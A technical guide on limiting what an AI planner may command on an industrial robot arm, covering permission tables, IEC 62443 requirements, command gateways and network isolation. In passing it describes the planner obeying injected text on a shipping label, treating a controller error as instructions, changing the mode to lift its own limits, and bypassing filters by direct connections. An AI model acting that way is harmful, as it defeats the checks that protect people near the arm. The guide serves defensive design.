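The integrator can solve this by recording what each person may request separately from what that person may do directly. The operator might have permission to request box unloading at normal speed, which would cover the necessary gripper movements. An engineer might also have permission to request full speed. The gateway then forwards a command only if the planner may send it and the person's request covers it. A few supporting commands, such as reading the joint positions, can depend on the planner's rights alone. Hardy's compiler also needed its own permission to write statistics to a directory that its users could not change.

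For this to work, the gateway needs to identify who made the request, and it should not rely on the planner for that information. The operator's login screen can issue a signed statement of who asked and for what, which the planner passes on but cannot alter. NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development that is meant to carry such information through a chain of people and agents and to narrow the rights at each delegation.

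Even so, the gateway can attribute a command to the wrong person. If the planner obeys a shipping label that reads "set speed to full", its command carries the permissions of whoever started the task. The gateway refuses the command if the operator started the task, but not if an engineer who may request full speed did. Engineers should therefore start routine jobs from an account with only an operator's request permissions.

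### Official advice on agent identity

The joint guidance of May 2026 is the most specific official advice so far, and it recommends more than IEC 62443 requires at the security levels most robot cells are likely to have.

| Advice in the joint guidance | Closest requirement in IEC 62443 |
|---|---|
| Give each agent its own keys or certificates | Unique identification under requirement 1.2, from SL 3 |
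| Keep a registry of agents and refuse any agent or key that is not in it | Account management from SL 1, identification of software from SL 2 |
| Use credentials that expire when the job is complete | None; password lifetimes for software at SL 4 come closest |
| Require fresh proof of identity before every privileged call | None; ISA mentions extra authentication for some functions only as a possibility |
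| Require proof that the agent's code is unmodified | None under identification; software integrity belongs to FR3 |

The registry takes little effort to maintain and is useful even in a small cell. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise comparing it periodically with the agents actually running, which could reveal a test planner that an engineer forgot to remove. They also warn against checking permissions only at startup, because an attacker can exploit an outdated approval. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges, and any delegation needs an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom.

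The agencies wrote this advice for IT environments and recommend agentic AI only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Moving 12 kg boxes with a robot arm near people may not be low-risk. To follow the guidance, an owner needs a risk assessment that covers the fencing and the safety controller as well as the planner's account.

NIST is at an earlier stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) mostly ask questions, including whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or depend on the task, whether to tie the identity to particular hardware, and how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict the agent's actions. Their proposed use cases cover office work, security analysis and software development, but not robots. One of the standards they are considering, SPIFFE, issues cryptographic identities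 to running programs and could suit a planner on an industrial PC.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to a November conference session on NIST's plans for a demonstration project (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). NIST has also published a follow-up post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), and in September it finalized separate guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026). NIST is still collecting comments on the project, and the planned practice guide does not exist yet. An integrator who wants unique keys and expiring credentials in an SL 2 cell will have to write them into the contract.

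## Deciding which commands, settings and modes the planner may use

The integrator and the owner can write the planner's permission table in six steps:

1. Write down the planner's duties.
2. List every command the robot accepts, on every interface.
3. Class each command by the worst it can do.
4. Grant only the commands that a duty needs.
5. Refuse everything else by default.
6. Switch off the interfaces that nobody needs.

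The duties come first because an integrator who starts from the command list can think of a use for almost everything on it.

### Writing down the duties

The planner in the example cell has two duties. The first is to move boxes of up to 12 kg from the pallet to the conveyor while the arm is in automatic mode, at a speed and grip that suit the box. The second is to report progress, and to pause and call the operator when it cannot move a box.

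A duty should describe the work, such as "move boxes of up to 12 kg", without naming any commands. Writing it as "adjust the payload setting for each box" would assume that the planner may use that setting before anyone has decided whether it needs to.

The owner should also list the related jobs that belong to other people. In this cell, the operator clears faults, and an engineer changes the gripper and edits programs. Without this list, someone will eventually argue that clearing faults is part of moving boxes, because no boxes move until the fault is cleared.

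### Listing the commands

A robot's command list can mix very different kinds of commands. Universal Robots' *Dashboard Server Remote Control Interface e-Series*, the manual for one network interface of a widely used family of robot arms, lists 33 commands. Thirteen only read information, such as the robot's serial number or whether a program is running. Others load, start, pause and stop programs, switch the arm's power on and off, and release its brakes. There are also commands to change the operating mode, unlock the arm after a protective stop (an automatic stop, for example after a collision) and restart the safety system.

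All of these commands go to the same network port, 29999, according to Universal Robots' *Dashboard Server Commands*. A firewall rule that opens this port so the planner can read the robot's status also lets through the command that restarts the safety system, unless the firewall can inspect individual commands.

The dashboard is only one of the robot's interfaces. It has no commands for direct motion, speed, payload, tool settings or electrical outputs, which are usually found in a robot's programming language or a separate data interface. Universal Robots' *Script Directory PolyScope X*, for the company's newer software, lists a direct_torque function for driving the joints and an interpreter mode for running statements as they arrive. The integrator has to list these too, because a planner that cannot start a program over the dashboard may still be able to move the arm with a script.

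Suppliers could do much of this work under the draft European amendment to part 4-2. CENELEC suggests that they give evaluators a list of all external interfaces and the functions, ports, protocols and services on each. The list would include each item's use, its default state, the reason for that default and whether an authorized user can disable it. This list is only suggested evidence, and a supplier might not share it with customers, so the integrator should ask for it in the contract.

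Software updates can add commands and change what existing ones do. The dashboard manual gives the version in which each command first appeared, such as 5.1.0 for restarting the safety system and 5.8.0 for generating a support file. Universal Robots notes that before version 5.22, the "power on" command could also release the brakes, which now takes a separate command. In those earlier versions, permission to power on the arm could therefore also allow the planner to release the brakes.

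Names can also mislead by leaving it unclear which way a program is copied. In control engineering, "downloading" a program normally means sending it to the controller. The open-source Robot Operating System (ROS) has a set of definitions for using the dashboard, *ur_dashboard_msgs*, which includes a service called DownloadProgram, but the name doesn't show whether the program goes into or out of the robot. The direction matters because copying a program in could change everything the arm does, while copying one out might reveal trade secrets.

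### Classing each command by the worst it can do

Six classes are enough for most robot arms. The worst outcome of a command is what would happen if the planner sent it at the worst moment with the worst arguments the robot will accept.

| Class | Real examples | Worst outcome | Related techniques in MITRE's catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Safety status, program state | Someone learns something confidential | Detect Operating Mode, Program Upload |
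| Run or pause an approved routine | Play, pause, stop | A tested movement at the wrong time | Execution through API |
| Change a setting | Speed, payload | A tested movement with the wrong speed or force | Modify Parameter |
| Direct motion | Direct joint torque | A movement that nobody has tested | Execution through API |
| Change a program or the configuration | Load program, load installation | Different behaviour in every later task | Program Download, Modify Program |
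| Change the mode or safety | Set operational mode, restart safety | Loss of protection for people | Change Operating Mode |

Some commands belong in a more serious class than their names suggest. On the dashboard, "load" loads both a program and its associated installation, a file of robot settings. The load fails if the installation requires someone to confirm its safety settings, but other settings may still change. The program file may also be unapproved. ROS's *Dashboard client* accepts an absolute path on the PolyScope 5 software, so the program can come from outside the robot's normal program folder. A command that can load any file should therefore be classed as a configuration change, while one that can start only four named, tested programs can be classed as a routine.

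Commands that don't move the robot, including those that seem only to read data, need the same care. The dashboard's "generate support file" command writes a compressed file containing reports, which include the robot's programs and configuration, to the robot or a USB drive. This can take up to 10 minutes. The "popup" command can show any text on the robot's screen, including a false message that the arm is safe to approach. Another command adds entries to the log that people would use to investigate an accident.

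MITRE's catalogue, which links 13 attack techniques to authorization enforcement, is a good check on the finished classes. For each technique, the integrator can ask which of the robot's commands would achieve the same result. For Device Restart/Shutdown, one such command is the dashboard's "shutdown", which an integrator might have put in the same class as "pause". The planner can carry on after a pause, but a shutdown turns the controller off and somebody has to start it again, so the command belongs at least with the configuration changes. For Modify Alarm Settings, the integrator should check "close safety popup", which removes a warning that the operator may not have read.

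The catalogue covers industrial controllers in general and has no technique specific to moving an arm, so a command that matches none of the 13 techniques can still be dangerous. For interfaces that execute commands, MITRE advises giving each user only the calls that user needs, which is also the aim of the table.

### Operating modes and safety settings

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), better known as ISO 10218-1:2025, is the international safety standard for industrial robots. It replaced an edition from 2011, and ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, an overview from the US standards institute, lists requirements for modes and for cybersecurity among the additions. The standard has three operating modes:

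- **Automatic:** the robot runs its task by itself, normally with people outside the fence or with other safeguards active.
- **Manual reduced speed:** a person sets up or programs the robot from close by, at no more than 250 mm/s. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* gives "T1" and "teach" as other names for this mode.
- **Manual high speed:** a person checks a program at higher speed, typically while holding an enabling switch that stops the arm when released.

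According to ANSI, the mode selector should be lockable in each position, for example with a key, and each position should allow exactly one mode. The manufacturer may replace the selector with another method that restricts access, such as access codes. Software cannot turn a key but can send a code, so if the robot uses codes, the planner must never have one.

The planner should not be able to choose the mode, because its own permissions depend on the mode. On the Universal Robots arm, automatic mode allows only playing programs, while manual mode allows loading and editing them. A planner that could select manual mode could therefore remove a restriction on itself. An engineer inside the fence, teaching a new position at reduced speed, also relies on the arm staying slow until someone at the selector changes the mode.

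Universal Robots offers a network command for setting the mode. Once a device has used it, the mode password stops working and nobody can change the mode from the robot's own screen until a second command hands control back. Universal Robots warns that the command is for equipment such as key-card readers and that the device should be near the robot. A person using a card there can see the arm, but a planner has no such view and may run on a server in another building.

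Despite this warning, the manual does not mark the command as available only in Remote Control, a separate setting that determines whether the robot accepts commands from the network. Eleven other dashboard commands, including those for loading and playing programs, require that setting. Remote Control is therefore a poor substitute for a permission table, because it enables all eleven commands together and does not block a mode change when it is off.

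When the robot refuses a command for this reason, it returns an error message with instructions to switch to Remote Control and reconnect. Unlike a human programmer, who knows whether that is appropriate, a planner built on a language model may treat the instructions as its next step. The program around the model should therefore replace the message with a plain refusal.

The standard's structure supports separating the choice of mode from the start of work. Its table of contents, published by DIN, lists modes (5.2.7) and the means of initiating automatic operation (5.2.9) in separate clauses. An annex in ISO (2025) links clause 5.2.7 to the European Machinery Directive's requirement on selecting modes. An operator can therefore select automatic mode at the cell, and the planner can then start approved routines without having the right to select a mode.

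The planner should not be able to change safety settings. These include the speed and force limits that the safety controller applies when other software, including the planner, fails. If the planner could raise a limit, a single mistake could both cause a dangerous movement and disable the protection against it. The contents of Universal Robots' *PolyScope X Software Handbook* list separate passwords for administration, the operating mode and safety, none of which the planner needs.

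Clearing a fault belongs in this class too, even though operators do it routinely. When someone tries to unlock a protective stop too soon, the dashboard returns "Always inspect cause of protective stop before unlocking". The robot cannot check that anyone has done so and can only impose a delay. The manual gives the delay as five seconds, but is inconsistent about whether it applies to every protective stop or only after more than 50 stops of one joint within eight hours. A planner allowed to unlock the arm could hit the same obstacle dozens of times before anyone noticed.

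### The permission table for the example cell

For each remaining command, the integrator asks which duty would fail without it. If none would, the planner does not get the command.

| Class | Command | Automatic mode | Manual modes | Limit or reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Joint positions | Yes | Yes | Shows where the arm is before the next routine |
| Read | Arm status | Yes | Yes | Shows whether the last routine finished |
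| Read | Operating mode | Yes | Yes | Shows whether the planner may start work |
| Read | Safety status | Yes | Yes | Helps the planner report why the arm stopped |
| Read | Gripper status | Yes | Yes | Shows whether the gripper holds a box |
| Read | Box count | Yes | Yes | Needed for progress reports |
| Routine | Move gripper above a box | Yes | No | Positions above the pallet only |
| Routine | Pick up box | Yes | No | Tested routine |
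| Routine | Place box on conveyor | Yes | No | Tested routine |
| Routine | Pause the arm | Yes | No | Ordinary stop, separate from the emergency stop |
| Setting | Speed | Yes | No | 100–1,500 mm/s; above 1,000 only at an engineer's request |
| Setting | Payload | Yes | No | 0–12 kg |
| Setting | Gripper force | Yes | No | 50–250 N |
| Setting | Placing height | Yes | No | 10–100 mm above the conveyor |
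| Direct motion | Move gripper to any position | No | No | The routines cover the job |
| Direct motion | Move joints to given angles | No | No | The arm could hit the fence or conveyor |
| Direct motion | Move until told to stop | No | No | A lost connection could leave the arm moving |
| Program or configuration | Load a program | No | No | Engineer's job |
| Program or configuration | Edit a program | No | No | Could change an approved routine |
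| Program or configuration | Change the tool definition | No | No | Can affect speed limits |
| Program or configuration | Reassign inputs and outputs | No | No | Could disconnect a sensor or the gripper |
| Mode or safety | Change the operating mode | No | No | Would change the planner's own permissions |
| Mode or safety | Clear a fault | No | No | Operator must look at the arm first |
| Mode or safety | Change safety settings | No | No | Protects people from the planner's mistakes |

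In automatic mode the planner may use 14 of the 24 commands. In either manual mode it may use only the six read commands, because the person at the arm should be the only source of movement. Even a change of payload could surprise someone guiding the arm by hand.

The robot may also report no mode. The Universal Robots dashboard returns "NONE" if nobody has set a password for the mode. The gateway should treat "NONE" and any other answer it does not recognize as manual mode.

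Refusing everything else by default keeps the planner's permissions from growing when a software update adds a twenty-fifth command. Part 4-2 gives this rule only weak support. ISA's guidance on CR 2.1 describes a role-based system that rejects any operation its permissions do not cover, but only as an example. CENELEC's draft omits the example and keeps the statement that the system has to verify that an operation is permitted. An enhancement of requirement 5.2 formally requires "deny by default" from SL 2, but for network traffic at the boundary of a security zone. A firewall can meet that requirement while letting all 24 commands through an open port. The integrator should therefore put the default for commands in the cell's specification.

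### Switching off what nobody needs

Least functionality means that a system should not offer functions it does not need. Requirement 7.7 (SR 7.7 and CR 7.7) calls for the ability to restrict unnecessary functions, ports, protocols and services. The requirement belongs to resource availability (FR7), but it also helps with use control because no account can misuse a service that is turned off.

CR 7.7 is the same from SL 1 to SL 4 and does not depend on who the user is. This makes it valuable in an SL 1 cell, where SR 2.1 does not restrict software. An assessor there cannot demand a permission table for the planner, but can still ask why the controller accepts program files over the network when no one has sent one for a year.

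The method is coarse because switching off a function removes it for everyone. In the example cell, the engineer loads a program only a few times a year, so the file-transfer service can stay off the rest of the time. The maintenance web page may have to stay on. The planner's interface must stay on, and each of its ten forbidden commands must still be refused unless the controller can disable individual commands.

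The integrator can write the name of a user and a duty beside each interface, then turn off any interface with no name beside it. The industrial PC needs the same check, because general-purpose computers often come with file sharing, remote login and messaging that an unloading cell doesn't need. On Universal Robots' robots, the settings for services and for remote login over Secure Shell (SSH) are under "Security".

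ISA says that functions beyond a baseline configuration should be off by default, and warns that offering several services from one component increases risk. CENELEC's draft would add interfaces to the list of things that a component must be able to restrict. But under the draft, what counts as necessary depends on the component's intended use, which the supplier defines. A supplier can reasonably say that remote program loading is part of a robot's intended use, even if this cell never uses it, so the integrator still has to do its own check when a component passes CR 7.7.

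### A few routines or many commands

The biggest decision in the table is whether to give the planner a few high-level routines or many low-level commands. The planner in the example cell can call "pick up box", and a program the integrator has tested works out the approach, the grip and the lift. The planner could instead have the three direct motion commands and work out each movement itself.

Routines are much easier to check than direct motion commands. The integrator can test "place box on conveyor" with light boxes, heavy boxes and a blocked conveyor, and then be fairly confident about later uses. Direct motion has far too many possibilities to test this way. Even if each of the six joints had only ten positions, one joint command would have a million possible targets, before counting the paths between them. Permission to move the joints also does very little to limit what the planner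 uses them for, because the same command can lift a box or push it through the fence.

Limiting the planner to four routines makes it less flexible, and flexibility is probably why the owner wanted a planner. Suppose a box falls on its side between the pallet and the fence. A planner with direct motion commands might find a way to reach it. The planner with four routines can only pause and call the operator, who has to stop the cell and pick up the box by hand. The owner will hardly notice if this happens once a month, but if it happens every hour, the planner is not serving its purpose, and someone will be tempted to give it every motion command.

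Adding another routine is usually better. For example, the integrator could write a "slide box towards the centre of the pallet" routine with a maximum distance of 100 mm and a low speed. The planner still decides when to use it and on which box. The integrator can start with a short list of routines and use a record of the planner's refused requests and calls for help to decide which others are worth adding.

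Each routine is only as safe as the program behind it. If another user can replace the "pick up box" program, the planner's permission to run it covers whatever the new program does. The approved routines therefore have to be stored where the planner cannot write, and the owner has to repeat the tests when an engineer changes one. Routines that are harmless on their own can also do damage in the wrong order, for example if the robot releases a box before the arm reaches the conveyor.

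Routines are the better choice for a repetitive job such as unloading boxes. Direct motion makes more sense in a development cell where engineers are still finding out what the robot needs to do, nobody is inside the fence, and nothing valuable is within reach.

### Common errors

The most damaging mistake is a wildcard grant, one permission that covers a whole group of commands. It may be a pattern such as "robot.*" or an open network port. The ROS driver for Universal Robots arms offers loading, playing and pausing as separate services, so an integrator can grant them one at a time, but it also defines a service called RawRequest. Judging by its name, RawRequest forwards any text to the dashboard, so a planner with access to it would not need the other permissions. Before granting a general-purpose command, the integrator should find out what other commands it can carry.

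Commands that change privileges have a similar effect, because a planner that can use one can give itself access to everything else in the table. Universal Robots' *Dashboard Server* lists changing the user access level as one of the interface's main functions, but the e-Series command list has no command for it. The function may apply to other models.

A setting that does not move the arm can still cause harm. The tool definition, for example, gives the gripper's size and the position of its tip. Suppose that a controller limits the speed at the tip to 250 mm/s, and the definition puts the tip 100 mm from the wrist's axis. The wrist may then turn at up to 2.5 radians per second. If the tip is really 300 mm from the axis, it can move at 750 mm/s, three times the limit, while the controller still calculates 250 mm/s. The example table therefore groups the tool definition with the configuration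 changes, and the planner may not change it.

The payload setting is harder to restrict because the planner needs it. ISO includes payload setting among the design topics of the robot safety standard. Some arms detect a collision by comparing the force on their joints with the force calculated from the payload setting. If the planner sets the payload to 12 kg while the gripper is empty, the calculation includes about 118 N of weight that is not there. A person pressing down on the gripper could supply a similar force, and the arm might not detect the contact. Both 0 and 12 kg are within the planner's limits, so a range alone cannot prevent this. If the gripper can weigh the box, the "pick up box" routine should set the payload itself, and the planner should not be allowed to use the command.

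The most sensible-looking mistake is to give the planner a copy of the operator's role. In the example cell, this lets the planner clear faults, which it should not do, and leaves out the four settings it needs, so the first test run fails. Someone in a hurry may then add the engineer's role, which gets the boxes moving but also lets the planner edit programs until someone reviews its account.

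## Choosing where the permissions are enforced

The permission table has no effect until some software refuses the commands it forbids. That software can be the program that hosts the planner, the messaging layer that carries its commands, a command gateway or the robot controller.

| Place | What it can tell apart | What could bypass it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host program | Commands, arguments and the original goal | Any other program on the same PC that can reach the robot | Low |
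| Messaging layer (ROS 2, OPC UA) | Programs or users, and topics or methods, but not arguments | Anything that reaches the controller without using the messaging layer | Certificates and permissions for every program |
| Command gateway | Users, commands, arguments and the robot's mode | Anything with another route to the controller | A separate device, custom software and a new point of failure |
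| Robot controller | Users and broad classes of action, or only ports and addresses | Someone with its administrator password, or a flaw in its software | Low if it has the function; otherwise the integrator usually can't add it |

The gateway is the best place for the full table in most cells, because it can check arguments and does not run on the planner's computer. The other three are useful as extra layers.

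### The program that hosts the planner

The host program sends camera images to the model and turns the model's answers into commands. A filter here takes little work to add. The integrator can describe only the 14 permitted commands to the model, which will then rarely output one of the other ten.

The filter is also easy to get around. The host program holds the login for the robot, so a bug in it can let a command skip the check, and a script that the planner writes and runs on the same PC might open its own connection to the robot. Developers working on the planner will probably edit the host program often and could remove a check by accident. An assessor should therefore not accept the filter as the cell's enforcement mechanism.

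### User rights in real controllers

A check in the robot controller is the hardest to bypass, because every command has to reach the controller before the arm moves. How much the controller can distinguish depends on the manufacturer.

ABB's *User Authorization system* describes an optional login system for the company's robot controllers. Each user belongs to a group, and each group has a set of rights called grants. A program can check beforehand whether it has a grant, but it cannot override the controller's decision.

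The grants are broad. ABB's *Struct Grant* lists 24 of them, two of them obsolete, and none limits a command's argument. RAPID, in the table below, is ABB's robot programming language.

| What the planner needs to do | Grant | What else the grant allows |
|---|---|---|
| Start a routine | ExecuteRapid | Stepping through the program and running service routines |
| Set a placing height stored in a program variable | ModifyRapidDataValue | Changing any other RAPID variable |
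| Open the gripper through an output signal | WriteIO | Simulating signals and disabling whole input/output units |
| Pause the arm | None, because ABB always allows a stop | – |

A planner with the WriteIO grant could open the gripper, but it might also be able to simulate the sensor signal that shows whether the gripper holds a box. Other controller settings may narrow what the grant allows. The grant closest to a value limit is the one for lowering the speed from 100% in automatic mode, and users no longer need it once the speed is below 100%. It seems to protect the production rate rather than people.

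The FullAccess grant automatically includes grants that ABB adds in later software versions, which defeats the rule of refusing new commands by default. Even without the grant for writing files, a user can still save a program to the controller's disk. The list of grants includes notes on an old software version, so integrators should check which grants their controller has.

ABB's newer OmniCore controllers also distinguish local clients, such as the handheld control panel, from remote clients, such as a PC. According to ABB's *API*, a remote client can start a program in automatic mode but not in manual mode, and it can never change the mode, which matches the example cell's permission table well. However, a browser-based web application can register as a local client if it needs functions such as jogging (moving the arm manually), according to the same guide. The integrator should find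 out whether the planner's account could register this way, and block the request at the gateway.

Universal Robots relies more on the network. According to its *Cybersecurity Threat Assessment*, a firewall restricts traffic by port and address. Some of the robot's interfaces cannot authenticate a client. On those, the controller can distinguish the planner's PC from another computer, but not the planner from other software on that PC.

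In a 2022 statement reproduced by NVD, the US vulnerability database, Universal Robots recommended that customers who need authentication use an encrypted SSH tunnel to reach the dashboard and several other interfaces. The tunnel authenticates whoever opens it but does not limit which commands pass through, so a planner with access to the dashboard could still restart the safety system.

#### When the controller's own check fails

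Universal Robots' *SAFETY NOTICE* (2026), dated 24 March, describes a fault the company found during internal testing. In software versions 5.17.0 to 5.25.0, some network services were running even though the robot's screen showed them as disabled. The firewall worked correctly.

The full text, in Automation Distribution's *Safety Notice* (2026), describes a second problem. Some services that can control the robot kept accepting remote commands while a person was using the handheld panel near the arm. This could injure someone only if a user opened a port and an outside party connected and moved the robot. Universal Robots rated the probability as low and had no reports of it happening. Version 5.25.1 fixes the fault, which did not affect PolyScope X.

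An AI planner makes one of those conditions much more likely, because it is an outside program that connects all day and sends movement commands. A gateway that refuses movement commands in manual mode would have protected the person at the panel despite the faulty software. Versions of PolyScope 5 before 5.25.1 also have a dashboard flaw that lets an attacker inject operating-system commands, according to a separate advisory from Universal Robots.

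New robots have come with secure administrator settings since version 5.17, but updating an older robot leaves its settings unchanged, according to Universal Robots' *Securely enable external access to services on UR cobots*. Two arms with the same software version can therefore have different ports open.

### Which controllers have a certificate

At least two manufacturers have an IEC 62443-4-2 certificate for a robot controller.

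| Manufacturer | What the certificate covers | Part | Stated level |
|---|---|---|---|
| KUKA | iiQKA.OS2 operating system with the KR C5 controller | 4-2 | SL 2 |
| FANUC | R-50iA controller | 4-1 and 4-2 | None given |
| Universal Robots | The company's development process | 4-1 | Maturity Level 2 |

KUKA (2026) announced its certificate in July and said it was the first robotics manufacturer to reach SL 2. A US press release in September, *KUKA Becomes First to Achieve Security Level 2 Certification for Robotics Industry* (2026), identifies the controller as the KR C5-2. FANUC (2024), citing its own research, had already called the R-50iA the world's first robot controller with third-party certification to parts 4-1 and 4-2. Both claims can be true if FANUC's certificate is for SL 1.

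Universal Robots' certificate, by contrast, is for a maturity level under part 4-1, which grades how a company develops its products and does not show that a particular robot can enforce permissions. *Data security and customer resilience* presents the certificate as a milestone in secure development, and *Cyber Security Management Certificate* names the certified company as Teradyne Robotics.

For a planner, KUKA's SL 2 is the most useful of these, because use control clearly starts to cover software at that level. But part 4-2 sets no minimum number of permissions, so even an SL 2 controller may have only one permission for all remote commands. The integrator should ask which foundational requirements the level applies to, which outside measures the evaluator assumed, and whether the evaluator tested software accounts.

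A certified controller can also have many access routes. The R-50iA catalogue from FANUC (2025) advertises the certificate alongside Python scripts on the controller and support for ROS 1 and ROS 2. Each of these features belongs on the integrator's list of interfaces.

### ROS 2 and OPC UA

ROS 2, the current generation of the Robot Operating System, passes messages between programs on named channels called topics. With DDS, the messaging software that ROS 2 has traditionally used, each program can have a certificate and a signed file listing the topics it may send to or receive from. The program at the other end checks this file, so the planner cannot extend its own permissions by editing its copy.

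Each ROS service handles one kind of request and uses its own pair of topics. The integrator can therefore let the planner call the "play" service but not the "load program" service. The permission check doesn't cover the content of a message, so a planner that is allowed to send arm movements on a topic can send any movement.

These protections are off until someone enables them. The integrator also has to select the "Enforce" setting, because otherwise a program whose security files are missing starts without security. If the robot driver (the program that translates ROS messages for the controller) starts without security, it accepts commands from any unsecured program. Programs in the same process normally share one identity, so the planner should run in its own process.

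OPC UA, a common standard for industrial communication, can attach permissions to each variable and each method (a function that a client can call). A role may have permission to read a variable but not write to it, or to call "start" but not "load". The standard suggests roles such as Observer, Operator and Engineer, and can restrict a role to particular applications as well as particular people. A planner could therefore have a role that works only with its own application certificate.

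Support for these role permissions is optional, so the integrator has to check whether the controller's OPC UA server includes it. The permissions also don't include value limits. A server may reject an out-of-range speed, but this depends on how the manufacturer implemented the server.

The main weakness of both systems is that they do not restrict commands sent to the robot through other interfaces. The ROS driver usually communicates with the robot over the manufacturer's own interface, which ROS security does not cover. If the driver runs on the planner's PC, the planner may be able to open the same connection and bypass every topic permission. Similarly, an OPC UA role has no effect on a command sent to the robot's dashboard.

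### What a gateway adds

*A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (Medam and Quinelato, 2026) centers on the distinction between admitting a session and permitting a function. An identity check at the boundary determines who may connect, but after that it cannot distinguish a request to read a value from a request to overwrite it. Medam and Quinelato cite a US government advisory from August 2026 on attacks against Siemens industrial controllers, in which the activity of concern included both reads and writes.

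Medam and Quinelato also consider old controllers that accept commands from any sender and can't hold a credential. For these, they move enforcement to the conduit, IEC 62443's term for the controlled path between security zones. A command gateway does the same for a robot. Their examples, a car plant and a battery storage site, are hypothetical, so they support the reasoning behind a gateway but do not show how well one works in a running plant.

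The gateway can check arguments because it reads the whole command. For example, a program can change an OmniCore controller's speed with a web request that contains the new speed as a percentage. A firewall that filters by port would treat this like any other web request. The gateway can compare the requested function with the permission table and the percentage with the speed limit.

If the connection uses encryption, the gateway has to be one end of it. The planner connects to the gateway, which opens a separate connection to the robot. This keeps the robot's password off the planner's PC. The gateway should also build a new command from the values it has checked instead of forwarding the planner's text, which could contain an extra instruction that the check missed.

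A gateway costs more than a filter. Industrial firewalls can often inspect common protocols but may not be able to parse a robot manufacturer's own commands, so the integrator may have to write the software and update it when the robot's interface changes. If the cell already has a PLC, the PLC can sometimes serve as the gateway. It could accept only a routine number and four values from the planner, so it would have no way to pass on a request to load a program.

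#### Delay

Under ISA's guidance, permission checks should not harm operational performance. Whether a gateway does depends mostly on how often the planner sends commands.

If the example cell takes 12 seconds per box, the planner sends ten commands in that time, and the gateway adds 20 milliseconds to each command, a box takes 12.2 seconds. The cell then moves about 295 boxes an hour instead of 300, a reduction few owners would object to.

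If the planner instead sent a new joint position every 2 milliseconds, the same delay would make each position arrive ten steps late, and an uneven delay could make the arm jerk. Fast control loops should therefore run between the robot controller and the motors, with the gateway checking only the slower commands that start them. If a design needs a fast stream from outside, the integrator has to enforce the limits in the controller or in a much faster gateway.

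### Closing every other route

The principle of complete mediation, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder named in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), requires a system to check every access to every object. They applied it to startup, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation, and warned against reusing the result of an earlier check because the user's authority may have changed since.

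In the example cell, if the gateway checks the mode only when the planner connects, the planner can keep moving the arm after an engineer selects manual mode and steps inside the fence. If a technician runs a cable around a broken gateway to keep production going, the planner has no limits until someone removes the cable.

In the most common failure, an integrator installs a gateway and sets the planner to use its address, but leaves the planner's PC and the robot controller on the same network switch. The planner's normal commands all pass through the gateway, so the cell seems to work. However, any program on the PC can still connect directly to the controller, and the gateway will have no record of the connection.

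The integrator can close this route in four steps:

1. Give the gateway two network ports, and connect the planner's PC to one and the robot controller to the other.
2. Turn off forwarding between the ports, so that only the gateway program can pass a command across.
3. Set the controller's firewall to accept connections only from the gateway's address, apart from any that maintenance needs.
4. Turn off the controller's unused services and wireless connections.

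The separate cables matter more than the firewall rule, because another computer on the same network could copy the gateway's address. The layout also fits Universal Robots' advice that nothing on an adjacent network should connect to the robot, because only the gateway connects to the arm, and it is on the robot's own network.

Indirect routes are easier to miss. The planner may be able to write to a shared folder from which the controller loads programs, or send a request to the conveyor's PLC, which has its own connection to the robot. The controller would then receive the command from a trusted sender. The integrator should list everything that can command the robot, including any remote-maintenance modem or engineer's laptop, and check whether the planner can influence any of it.

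### When the controller relies on something else

Part 4-2 does not require a component to do everything itself. For account management, ISA accepts a controller that relies on a higher-level system, such as a company directory that stores all the logins. The integrator then has to consider what happens when that system is unavailable. In the example cell, the planner can lose access until the directory is available again, but the operator must still be able to stop the arm.

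CCSC 2, the constraint on compensating countermeasures, covers the more general case of a component that cannot meet a requirement on its own. ISA requires the component's documentation to describe the countermeasures that the system applies to meet the requirement once the component is part of it. For example, a robot manufacturer whose controller can't limit software users could specify a gateway and a separate network.

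SEW-EURODRIVE's *Fulfillment of the requirements from IEC 62443-4-2* takes this approach for drives and recommends measures for reaching a level "comparable to SL 1" in a complete system. A system that uses the drive without those measures does not reach that level.

CCSC 2 leaves a gap for planners. It puts the duty on the component's documentation, but a robot manufacturer can't describe a gateway that an integrator designs two years later. The integrator should therefore keep a separate record with the following information:

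- the requirement that the controller does not meet, such as enhancement 1 of CR 2.1
- the commands and values that the gateway checks
- the network connections that must stay closed for the gateway to work
- what the arm does if the gateway fails
- who may change the gateway's permission table, and which version is in use

Medam and Quinelato use a similar record for each access rule, listing its trigger, the resulting action, where it is enforced and the matching IEC 62443 requirement. They found no equivalent in their chosen standards for three of their rules. One of the three ties enforcement to a policy version, and another refuses roles that nobody has classified. An integrator who wants either rule in a robot cell should put it in the specification.

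The gateway is a component, so the target security level also applies to it. A gateway with a shared administrator password would therefore be a poor choice for bringing a controller up to SL 2.

### An arrangement for the example cell

The example cell should use a gateway on a small, dedicated industrial computer between the planner and the robot controller. The gateway enforces the full permission table. It logs in to the controller with an account that has only the rights needed for the 14 permitted commands, so a fault in the gateway cannot give the planner full access to the controller.

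The host program offers the model the same 14 commands. If the cell uses ROS 2, the robot driver runs on the gateway's computer or behind it, never on the planner's PC. The operator's panel and the emergency stop connect to the robot without passing through the gateway.

| What the planner attempts | Host program | Gateway | Robot controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load a program | Does not offer the command | Refuses | Refuses if the gateway's account lacks the right |
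| Set the speed to 2,000 mm/s | May refuse | Refuses | Probably accepts |
| Pick up a box in manual mode | May refuse | Refuses | Depends on the model |
| Connect directly to the controller | No protection | No protection | Firewall refuses, and no cable connects the two |

ROS 2 certificates are probably not worth adding in a cell this small. ISA recommends using as few authentication mechanisms as possible within a zone, because each one makes the accounts harder to manage. The certificates make more sense on a mobile robot with dozens of programs, where a single gateway would not cover the traffic between them.

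Several symptoms point to a faulty arrangement.

| Symptom | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Unloading continues after someone unplugs the gateway | The planner has another route to the controller |
| The controller's log contains commands that are missing from the gateway's log | Another program or device is also commanding the robot |
| The planner's commands appear under an administrator's name | The gateway's account has too many rights |
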